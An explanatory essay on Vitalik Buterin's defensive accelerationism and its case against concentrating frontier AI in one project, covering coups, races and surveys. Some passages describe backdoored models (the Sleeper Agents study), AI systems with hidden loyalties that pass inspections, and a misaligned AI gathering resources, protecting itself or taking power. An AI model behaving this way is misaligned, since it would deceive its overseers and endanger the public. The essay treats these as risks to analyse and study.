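# Defensive accelerationist objections to centralizing frontier AI development for safety

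## What is defensive accelerationism, and what would centralizing AI mean?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power ahead of those that favour attack or concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named it in November 2023. It covers vaccines, computer security and much else, but artificial intelligence is its hardest case. Buterin shares the fear that a very capable AI system could escape human control and wipe out or permanently subdue humanity. Some people with that fear want to centralize AI development by having one organization, or a few, build the most advanced systems under close guard. Buterin thinks such an organization could itself cause a catastrophe.

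Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Centralization means reducing the number of bodies that may build or control frontier AI, by merger, monopoly or permit. A law that made every developer run the same safety test would not be centralization, unless the test were so expensive that only a few could afford it.

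### Attack, defence and free government

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) began as a disagreement among people who were optimistic about technology. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" praising technology and the markets that build it. Buterin (2023) replied in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023), and agreed with much of the manifesto. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy in which the century's overall rise dwarfs the drops during both world wars, and he called the costs of delaying technology by even a decade "incredibly high". But he argued that the pursuit of profit does not automatically steer development toward good technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to act, and solar power became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid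 for research.

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from an older idea, differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Buterin defines an attack broadly, as an act that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. A technology favours defence if it makes attacks easier to withstand, and it suits d/acc best if people can use it without relying on a large central body.

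Buterin's examples fall into four areas. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and fast vaccines. In computing, he separates cyber defence, where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is (such as someone breaking into a digital wallet), from information defence, where they often cannot. For information defence, he likes Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

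Buterin also makes a political argument, that free government is easier to keep where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, which gives great power to its cantons, decides major questions by referendum, and has survived severe outside pressure partly through good political strategy and partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He also cites Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, similar terrain helped people stay free of the surrounding states. His contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, which is open to any army on horseback. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains his reasoning. Where attack is easy, people face either a war of all against all, which ends in rule by the strongest, or a protector who takes charge and never leaves.

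Geography is weak evidence that easy defence makes societies free. The cases are hand-picked, and Afghanistan is mountainous and hard to conquer but no model of liberty. The more modest claim that easy defence helps an existing free society to last still holds. Buterin contrasts the Swiss with "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles are a defensive technology, but they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from their neighbours. Defensive technology therefore does not guarantee decentralization, which d/acc treats as a separate requirement.

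Technologies are also hard to sort into offensive and defensive. Kevin Owocki supports d/acc, but in *d/acc Ecosystem* he asks which technologies count as defensive and how to measure the harm they prevent. Buterin accepts that the boundary is not always clear. He classes nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral.

### The quarrel with e/acc

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that was gaining followers when Buterin wrote, holds that technological progress is so beneficial that people should speed it up. Buterin sympathizes with this view in many cases, and he shares the movement's impatience with drug regulators who delay treatments, but he hesitates over weapons. He argued that enthusiasm for military technology makes sense only if you believe the dominant power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, and he was unwilling to stake everything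 on the present and future morals of the American government. His objection applies directly to AI, because any proposal to let one trusted country build superintelligence first depends on the same assumption.

Some people who call themselves d/acc drop the defensive part and want only to put AI into as many hands as possible. Buterin also rejects this approach. He wrote in 2025 that it might prevent dictatorship by one particular group, but that it leaves attack easy and does not adequately address the risk that AIs disempower humans altogether. In a February 2026 post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he again contrasted choosing a direction for AGI with "undifferentiated acceleration".

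### Why AI is the exception

Buterin is usually optimistic about technology because when one version causes a problem, people build the next version to fix it, as they did with smog. That argument is weaker for AI, because extinction would leave nobody to build the next version. He regards AI as a new type of mind with a serious chance of overtaking human intelligence, and he sees few precedents for such a change, one being humans surpassing monkeys.

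Buterin's first fear is misaligned superintelligence. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence would probably find it useful to gather resources and protect itself, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the system's safety. Nobody yet knows how to make a machine care about people in a way that would hold up in unexpected situations. Buterin called the hypothesis speculative and noted that it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Many specialists take it seriously. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith reports a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording, and the average was between 15 and 20 percent. Buterin also fears that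 a superintelligence that spared humanity might keep people as something like pets.

Buterin's second fear is a human dictatorship that never ends. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch, police and fight for them, and AI could remove that need. Past tyrannies fell or decayed, and their subjects recovered. Buterin worries about lock-in, a distribution of power that can no longer be reversed, and he ranks this outcome near extinction only because it would be permanent.

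Because d/acc fears both extinction and permanent dictatorship, it rejects any safety plan that prevents one by bringing on the other. This is too strict as an absolute rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving one body control of AI cut the chance of extinction from 15 percent to 5 percent and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 5 percent to 10 percent. If the two outcomes exclude each other, the total risk of an irreversible disaster would fall from 20 percent to 15 percent, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse than tyranny should accept the trade. If the risk of dictatorship rose to 20 percent instead, the total would rise to 25 percent. The choice depends on how much safer a single controller would make AI, how likely that controller is to become tyrannical, and how much worse extinction would be than tyranny. Buterin wrote cautiously in 2023 that top-down rules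 might reduce the risk of extinction and still raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism.

### How far d/acc is from "just stop"

Defensive accelerationism is less opposed to delay than the word "acceleration" suggests. Buterin has two objections to slowing technology down. Delay means lost lives and wealth, and whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead, so it cannot hold forever short of a totalitarian world, although he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. But when the alternative is monopoly, he leans towards delay. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see one group (a corporation, a government or a multinational body) monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents were presumably people who already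 follow a blockchain founder and dislike monopolies, so the results are not a guide to wider public opinion. They did lead Buterin to ask whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than restricting the work to a few groups.

AI safety researchers argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In response, he proposed legal liability in 2025 and, if that proved too weak, a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

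Calls to stop have since grown much louder. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories could destroy humanity, and Smith reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison terms of 20 years. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of either lets AIs take charge or is at least as doomed. The writer Scott Alexander calls one version of this stance SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that worried employees, companies and countries should stop even if their rivals carry on. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin presents quitting and speaking out as one option for people who think their own work is too dangerous. He differs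 from those calling for a halt mainly over what should follow it. He sees a halt as a way to gain time to build defences, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

### Who else thinks this way

People have taken up parts of d/acc. The startup investor Entrepreneur First runs a programme under the related name "def/acc". The careers organization 80,000 Hours recommended the programme to listeners of its interview with Buterin. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, read the first essay sympathetically, as a synthesis of attitudes that people usually see as in tension.

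AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reaches similar conclusions without using the term "defensive accelerationism". The group had predicted that the race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, nearly the same two outcomes Buterin fears. *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. However, its plan relies on a verified deal between states, whereas Buterin puts defensive technology first and treats any slowdown as a stopgap.

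People who fear AI can still disagree about how to make it safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, raised about $500 million from cryptocurrency that Buterin gave it in 2021. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he has since distanced himself from its political campaigning, which he fears could produce solutions "both authoritarian and fragile", such as a government backing one approved company. He has instead put about $40 million into secure hardware and related defences.

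### Three ways to centralize

Proposals to put frontier AI into fewer hands take three main forms:

- A national project is a single AGI effort that one government leads or controls.
- An international laboratory is a single AGI effort that several states own or govern jointly.
- A licensing regime is a set of rules under which developers may train or release frontier models only with official permission.

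Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of a national race. According to Buterin's summary, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should gain a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits on its AI hardware. The "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, is a proposal for an international laboratory.

Much the same reasoning supports all three. A developer that pauses for six months to test its system risks losing to one that does not, so every developer has a reason to test less than it would like. This pressure eases as the number of rivals falls. Centralizing also makes models easier to protect from theft. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model, and one site is easier to guard well than twenty. Finally, if a system starts to behave dangerously, a single body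 can halt the work with one decision, whereas twenty developers must first agree that the danger is real and then trust one another to stop. Licensing secures these benefits only in part, because the licensed firms still compete, but it does give a regulator the power to refuse permission.

D/acc does not oppose every restriction. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1, and Buterin approved. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he considers discriminating between uses far less serious than discriminating between users. Centralization restricts who can build AI, and often who can use it.

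A private version of the same idea needs no law. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen, so he wants to keep a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, safety-minded laboratories would race ahead of less trusted ones, use their lead to make the technology safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, grants that the plan is far more thoughtful in tone than open calls for national dominance, but argues that the two are functionally the same because in both, self-described good guys accelerate towards a dangerous technology to reach it before the bad guys do.

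## Why does d/acc fear a single controller?

Buterin objects to both Plan C and a national race because either would give a small group enormous power before anyone knew how the group would use it. He fears that a dictatorship could become permanent because AI could remove three practical limits on rulers: distance, limited attention and the need for other people's cooperation.

### The limits that AI could remove

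In his 2023 essay, Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor could claim total authority over a distant province, but he had to govern it through local officials, who diluted his orders and pursued their own interests, so people there kept some practical freedom. Buterin acknowledges that they were also at the mercy of local bullies whom the emperor could not restrain. Modern transport made distance matter much less in the twentieth century, which he thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s.

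Even those empires could suppress only the dissent they noticed, and noticing it took many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of around 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people, and it relied on an even larger number of informants. Buterin draws a comparison with OpenAI, which in 2023 served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, or 200,000 customers for each employee. He fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, tightly control a whole country. The comparison is loose, because customers want the service while dissidents try to hide. But AI can examine what phones and cameras already record, which is far more than any police force has time to review.

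In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin, who comes from Russia, describes how Russian police already use AI against protesters. They let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who came and who led it, and knock on those people's doors at two in the morning days or months later. He believes Russian forces used the same method in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in March 2022. This is good evidence that AI helps repressive governments, but weaker evidence against having a single frontier developer, because Russia did it without leading the world in AI and could have bought or copied what it needed in a competitive market.

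The need for cooperation is a more important limit. A ruler can order soldiers to fire on a crowd, but needs them to obey. Buterin writes that people in the chain of command have prevented nuclear wars, allowed the opening of the Berlin Wall and saved lives during the Holocaust. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and reported it as one. Historians still argue over whether he prevented a war, since he had no authority to launch anything himself. In November 1989 Harald Jäger, who was in charge of a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate without orders. The Holocaust also shows that human conscience is an unreliable check, because huge numbers of people cooperated with it.

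Rulers who rely on human soldiers need to give them a reason to fight. Buterin quotes a blogger saying that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans before he could start his war. With an army of robots, Buterin writes, a dictator could get drunk, take offence at something on Twitter and invade a neighbouring country the same night.

Engineers could build military robots that refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more dependably than frightened conscripts do. But this check disappears when the person giving the orders also decides which ones the robots will refuse.

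Companies also depend on their employees' cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no public explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. OpenAI had put a non-profit board in control partly so that somebody could stop the company if profit and safety conflicted. Buterin called the result "an abject failure" that put key decisions in the hands of five unaccountable people with secret information. (The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them removed him.) The episode supports his distrust of small, secretive groups. It also shows that employees could still limit the board's power, because the board could not replace them. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its employees would have much less leverage.

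### Why abuse might become permanent

Past tyrannies ended in several ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In much of Eastern Europe in 1989, soldiers and officials stopped defending their governments. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death. To last forever, a tyranny would have to prevent all of these endings. A ruler with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from disobedience, and an AI system could go on enforcing his instructions after his death. The number of controllers matters so much to this argument because a ruler who controls the only advanced AI in the world has no foreign army to fear. A dictator who uses AI against his own people is terrible, but his subjects can flee and outsiders can help them as long as other countries have comparable AI. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power into one organization would create a "Big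 Brother from which there is no escape".

The claim that a single controller could rule forever is the most speculative part of the argument. The AI systems would have to keep working as intended for centuries, and the people at the top would have to avoid turning them on one another. But the fear does not depend on permanence, because most people would reject the risk of a world dictatorship that lasted even 200 years.

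Buterin asks people who would trust their own government with this power to imagine that it went instead to a major government picked at random, which might be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Even the American government changes hands, so anyone who designs a single AI project around leaders they trust should expect it to pass to leaders they don't. Buterin mentioned that prediction markets at the time gave Donald Trump a 52 percent chance of becoming the next president and Joe Biden 35 percent.

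How much this worries people seems to depend a good deal on where they come from. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he tends to trust authority probably because he grew up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government. The technologist Ramez Naam, who opposes concentrated control of AI, was born in Egypt and heard family stories about life under its dictatorship. Neither background settles who is right. Wiblin's experience shows that some governments restrain themselves, but the government he described needed its citizens' cooperation.

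### How a few people could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such an abuse might begin. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Coups have always needed accomplices, and even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. AI that could do all these jobs would let a plotter manage without them.

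One way to start seizing power would be to build AI systems that are openly loyal to a single person. A president could press the armed forces to buy autonomous weapons quickly because a rival country is doing the same, and insist that the weapons put his commands first. The law might forbid this, but enforcing it would then depend on machines that obey him. If he used them against the legislature, strikes and mass resignations would achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' work. He could later replace his own supporters with AI too, so he would not have to keep them happy.

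A plotter could also hide an AI system's loyalty. Suppose an AI company has already replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that answer to the chief executive. He tells them to make the next model appear law-abiding while secretly serving him. That model helps design its successor and passes on the hidden loyalty, as do later models, until the company sells one to the army. The systems pass the army's tests and wait for his orders, and no human except the chief executive needs to know about the loyalty.

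Researchers have shown that part of this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. But these models reacted to a simple trigger the researchers had chosen. Carrying out a secret plan over years and through several generations of models, without being caught by hostile inspectors, would be much harder.

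The third danger that *AI-enabled coups* describes is that a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves. Company executives or officials could restrict access on reasonable-sounding security grounds, then set millions of copies to work on weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They might build an automated force of their own or hack into the army's existing one. They would not need to control the whole force, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

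Having only one frontier developer would make this kind of exclusive access much easier. A plotter's rivals can search for hidden loyalties and defend against attacks if they have similar AI of their own, but nobody outside a single developer would have it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for secret loyalties and share the most advanced systems with several different bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Only this last measure requires more than one developer. A single national project could, for example, give the courts and the legislature access to the same model that the president uses, although the president might later withdraw that access.

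These scenarios assume AI that can replace soldiers, officials and researchers almost completely, and no government can yet do without so many people. They also assume that the AI does what the plotter wants. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argued that a person attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI with weapons and government, and cannot easily bring in people to supervise it because the plan is to do without them. If this is right, an attempt at dictatorship could also lead to extinction, and a single project that lowers the risk of an accident in ordinary times could raise it if somebody tried to misuse the project.

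In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar concluded that merging Western efforts into one would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about than to push for or against a merger. Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think misalignment is. They put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many people in the field give, and admitted that they had not modelled whether that danger might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent could accept all their arguments about coups and still want a single project.

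### When the centre makes the mistake

A central body can also do great harm without meaning to. People usually propose one to control dangers from elsewhere, but Buterin replied in 2025 that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and gave three examples from Covid. Several major governments funded research in which scientists made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and this research may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination led to a political backlash that could last for decades.

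His strongest example is the WHO, which told the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne and did not plainly call it airborne until late 2021. Many governments and hospitals around the world repeated the mistake because they followed the WHO's advice, and they concentrated on washing hands and cleaning surfaces when they should have been improving ventilation.

Many virologists think the virus passed to humans from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, while several American intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. Buterin wrote only that the research "may have been" the source. Even if it was, the example does not clearly favour decentralization. Several governments were funding such research, and many laboratories around the world handle dangerous viruses. Someone who wants to centralize AI could reasonably conclude that there should have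 been fewer such laboratories.

The mandates provoked anger, but people disagree about how many lives they saved and how much of the later distrust they caused. National and local governments imposed very different rules, so the mandates were examples of coercion more than of a single world authority. Covid vaccines complicate the picture further because Buterin counts fast vaccines among the best defensive technologies, and governments sped them up by spending billions of dollars on development and advance orders.

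The WHO's mistake shows how outsiders can correct a central body. In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognize airborne transmission. They could do this because they had published studies to cite and their own laboratories. Outsiders might have neither if one guarded AI project held the most advanced models and kept its research secret. Buterin makes a related complaint about secrecy in biotechnology, which he considers a milder, overlooked form of centralized control. He also worries about militaries because they take frightening risks in secret and safety laws usually exempt them.

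A central body also has advantages in preventing mistakes. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues, in a deliberately one-sided way, against letting a single project develop advanced AI first, but it still concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. A body that makes the rules for everyone can spread a good precaution as quickly as the WHO spread a bad one. Buterin's argument is most persuasive when the central body would both do the dangerous work and decide whether it is safe. A regulator that builds nothing would be less likely to cause an accident, though it could still impose bad advice on everyone.

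### Do other people share the fear?

Many people seem to fear a single controller of AI, at least among people like Buterin's followers. In 2023 he ran nine polls, asking about three possible monopolists on each of three platforms, and in every poll respondents preferred delaying AI to letting one group monopolize it. He concluded that people do not trust any specific institution with the power to build superintelligence.

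The polls are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Apart from the bias in who answered, the audiences on the three platforms probably overlapped, so the nine results are not independent. The question also left out the arrangement at the time, in which several companies competed, so anyone who preferred that had to choose between two options they did not want.

Surveys of representative samples give a more mixed picture. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight at all. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion,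 but it could also mean that people distrust everyone on the list, as Buterin would expect. The answers alone do not show which interpretation is right.

More than half of the respondents who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. This is awkward for d/acc, because a multinational partnership that operates the world's most capable AI is very close to the international laboratory that Buterin warns against. The multinational partnership also appealed most to people who cared about oversight. Each extra point that respondents gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, raised their odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23 percent and lowered their odds of choosing private firms.

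Other surveys show the same interest in shared control. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, Americans preferred international coordination on AGI to full American control by 49 to 41 percent, and public AI infrastructure to private companies by 50 to 37 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations and national regulators ranked highest, and technology companies ranked fourth. According to the institute's summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about half of adults favoured scientific organizations of some kind.

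The Future of Life Institute survey also supports Buterin, since people seem to take his two fears about equally seriously. Shown a list of risks from superhuman AI, 66 percent of respondents called human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 65 percent said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. Just under two-thirds also supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. However, the institute campaigns on these issues, and respondents had just read its descriptions of the technology and its list of dangers, so the figures may overstate how much people worry about these dangers in everyday life.

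The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* also found support for delay, with 82 percent of 1,007 likely voters saying companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Support for government inspection of AI doesn't imply support for government ownership, but it does show that most Americans don't oppose central authority as such.

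National rivalry could change some of these answers. In June 2026, 43 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 54 percent among Republicans, 34 percent among Democrats and 26 percent among people under 30. Voters who want the country to lead don't necessarily want it to have a monopoly, but they might accept a national project if a politician told them it was the only way to stay ahead. None of these surveys included Buterin's choice between monopoly and delay. All the respondents were also Americans, and people in other countries have more reason to fear an American monopoly.

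### Would a few companies be any better?

Supporters of a public project reasonably reply that keeping governments out would still concentrate frontier AI in a few companies, run by people nobody elected. A democratic government at least has to face elections, courts and a legislature. Buterin accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that either continuing to develop AI in the present way or nationalizing it could lead to totalitarian control.

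Figures on computing power support the reply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines. Companies owned about 40 percent of their total computing performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The largest machine, Colossus, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Its hardware, including about 200,000 chips, cost roughly $7 billion. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and stop in early 2025, so the exact shares are uncertain, but few organizations can spend that much. There are also few leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's survey named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when explaining to respondents who was working on expert-level AI. The list would still be short with xAI and the main Chinese companies added.

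Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI* that competition between several closed laboratories is much less risky than a single laboratory, and that openly available models reduce the risk further. He also denies that AI is a natural monopoly, a market in which one supplier tends to push out all the others. Customers can switch between language models at almost no cost, whereas moving to a new operating system means giving up the software that runs on the old one.

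Whether having several companies reduces the risk of a takeover depends on how well they can stop one another, as a rough calculation with made-up numbers shows. If five equal companies each have a leader with a 2 percent chance of trying to seize power, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one of them tries, compared with 2 percent for a single project. If the single project's leader would succeed four times out of five, the risk of a successful takeover is 1.6 percent. With five companies, the risk is only about 1 percent if the others could stop nine attempts in ten, but it rises to about 2 percent if they could stop only four in five, which makes the single project safer. Carefully choosing and supervising the single project's leader could also change which arrangement is safer.

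Companies can stop one another only while they are roughly equal, and Buterin doubts they will stay that way. If every company's AI improves by the same percentage each year, a company 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But AI that helps to build better AI may improve faster the better it already is. Suppose its percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, and one company starts at 1.1 while another starts at 1. When the second company reaches 5, the first is above 9, and when the second reaches 10, the first is at 110. Low switching costs would not prevent this, because the leader could pull ahead through its own research without taking any customers from its rivals.

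Who builds AGI first might matter more than whether the builder is a company or a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI would determine the world's future, and sharing its power would be its own choice. The essay calls this speculative, and its likelihood depends on how quickly AI improves and how concentrated the work is. If the essay is right, opposing a national project would not be enough to prevent a single controller. Buterin would also have to slow the leading company or help others catch up.

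Naam's position is easier to defend than Buterin's, because Naam does not think an AI model by itself poses a material risk of extinction. He says he would reconsider if he came to believe it did. Buterin does believe it, and in 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at about 8 or 9 percent. He therefore cannot treat competition between companies as safe, even if it makes a dictatorship less likely.

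The reply shows that the status quo is also a problem for d/acc, but not that a public project would be an improvement. Companies now have the AI, while governments have the armies, the police and the power to make laws, so each can restrain the other to some extent. A national project would put all of these under the same leadership. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China had 15 percent. An American government that took over its country's developers and their machines would therefore directly control most of the world's AI computing power instead of only regulating it.

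## Would a national AGI project end the race or intensify it?

Supporters of a national project know that it would concentrate power. They accept this because they believe that the United States is already racing China and that one well-guarded American project could get far enough ahead to slow down when the work became dangerous.

### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that millions of copies would then make years of progress in months. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and expected the American government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading laboratories and cloud companies could work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, possibly without being formally nationalized.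 Allied democracies could take part, and the core researchers could move to a secure site.

According to Aschenbrenner, the most dangerous time is the short period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If China is two months behind, an American project that stops for three months to check whether its AI is deceiving its developers will lose the race. If China is two years behind, the project can stop for six months and still win. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead of this size and be willing to use part of it for such pauses.

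He was also more conciliatory towards China than Buterin's summary suggests. Once it was clear that America would win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on superintelligence. But China would still be accepting terms from a country it could no longer resist, and would have to trust that country to keep its promise.

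In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get America to AGI first at the top of its recommendations. It asked Congress for long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give the work the highest priority for supplies. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the commission did not propose using any of the lead to work on safety.

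The official steps that followed were smaller. In January 2025 Donald Trump announced the Stargate data centres at the White House, but private companies are paying for them. That November he signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. The order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission is meant to speed up science, and the order left frontier development with the companies. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, described the prevailing approach as letting the companies race ahead and trusting them to slow down if things get dangerous.

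Buterin wrote in January 2025 that Aschenbrenner's strategy "could combine the flaws of multipolar races and centralization". Both countries would have reason to hurry and skimp on testing until America won, and then one government would hold the power that d/acc supporters fear most. Buterin makes the same complaint about export controls on AI chips, which rely on trusting one's own side and not the other. If limits are necessary, he would rather do the hard work of negotiating ones that apply equally to everyone.

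### Would merging widen the lead?

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western project with several, focusing on whether a merger would make the race worse. Merging would reduce racing among Western companies, since no Western rivals would be left, but they think the gain is smaller than it looks because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

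Some evidence supports this last effect, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and it covers only practices that help with hiring. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

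Competition can also lower standards. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and that it would announce the change. Even so, one careless company could give another a reason to be less careful. A merger would remove this problem domestically, which counts in its favour.

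The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the size of the American lead matters most, because a country that is well ahead has less need to rush. Speeding up now could therefore allow more caution later, and a merger might speed up development by pooling the chips of all the Western companies. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer independent teams trying out new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than America. It might also try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

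Suppose, as a made-up example, that America is nine months ahead and a merger brings its AGI forward by six months. If China responds by speeding up its own AGI by eight months, the lead shrinks to seven months, and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner, with less safety research done. If China speeds up by only two months, the lead grows to 13. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the race would probably intensify, but they acknowledge that China may lack the chips to keep up. In early 2025, America had about five times China's AI supercomputing performance, which suggests that this is a serious possibility.

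A supporter of centralization could also welcome the bureaucracy. If the main danger is that AI improves faster than anyone can make it safe, more committees and fewer bold experiments would help by slowing the project down. This works only while the project has a comfortable lead. If China were close behind, a slow project would soon face the same pressure to cut corners that companies face now.

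### Would anyone spend the lead?

A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it slows down. Davidson and Hadshar think this could be harder for a national project than for a company. If a government has justified the project to voters as a way to beat China, its leaders will find it difficult to announce a six-month halt, however far ahead they are.

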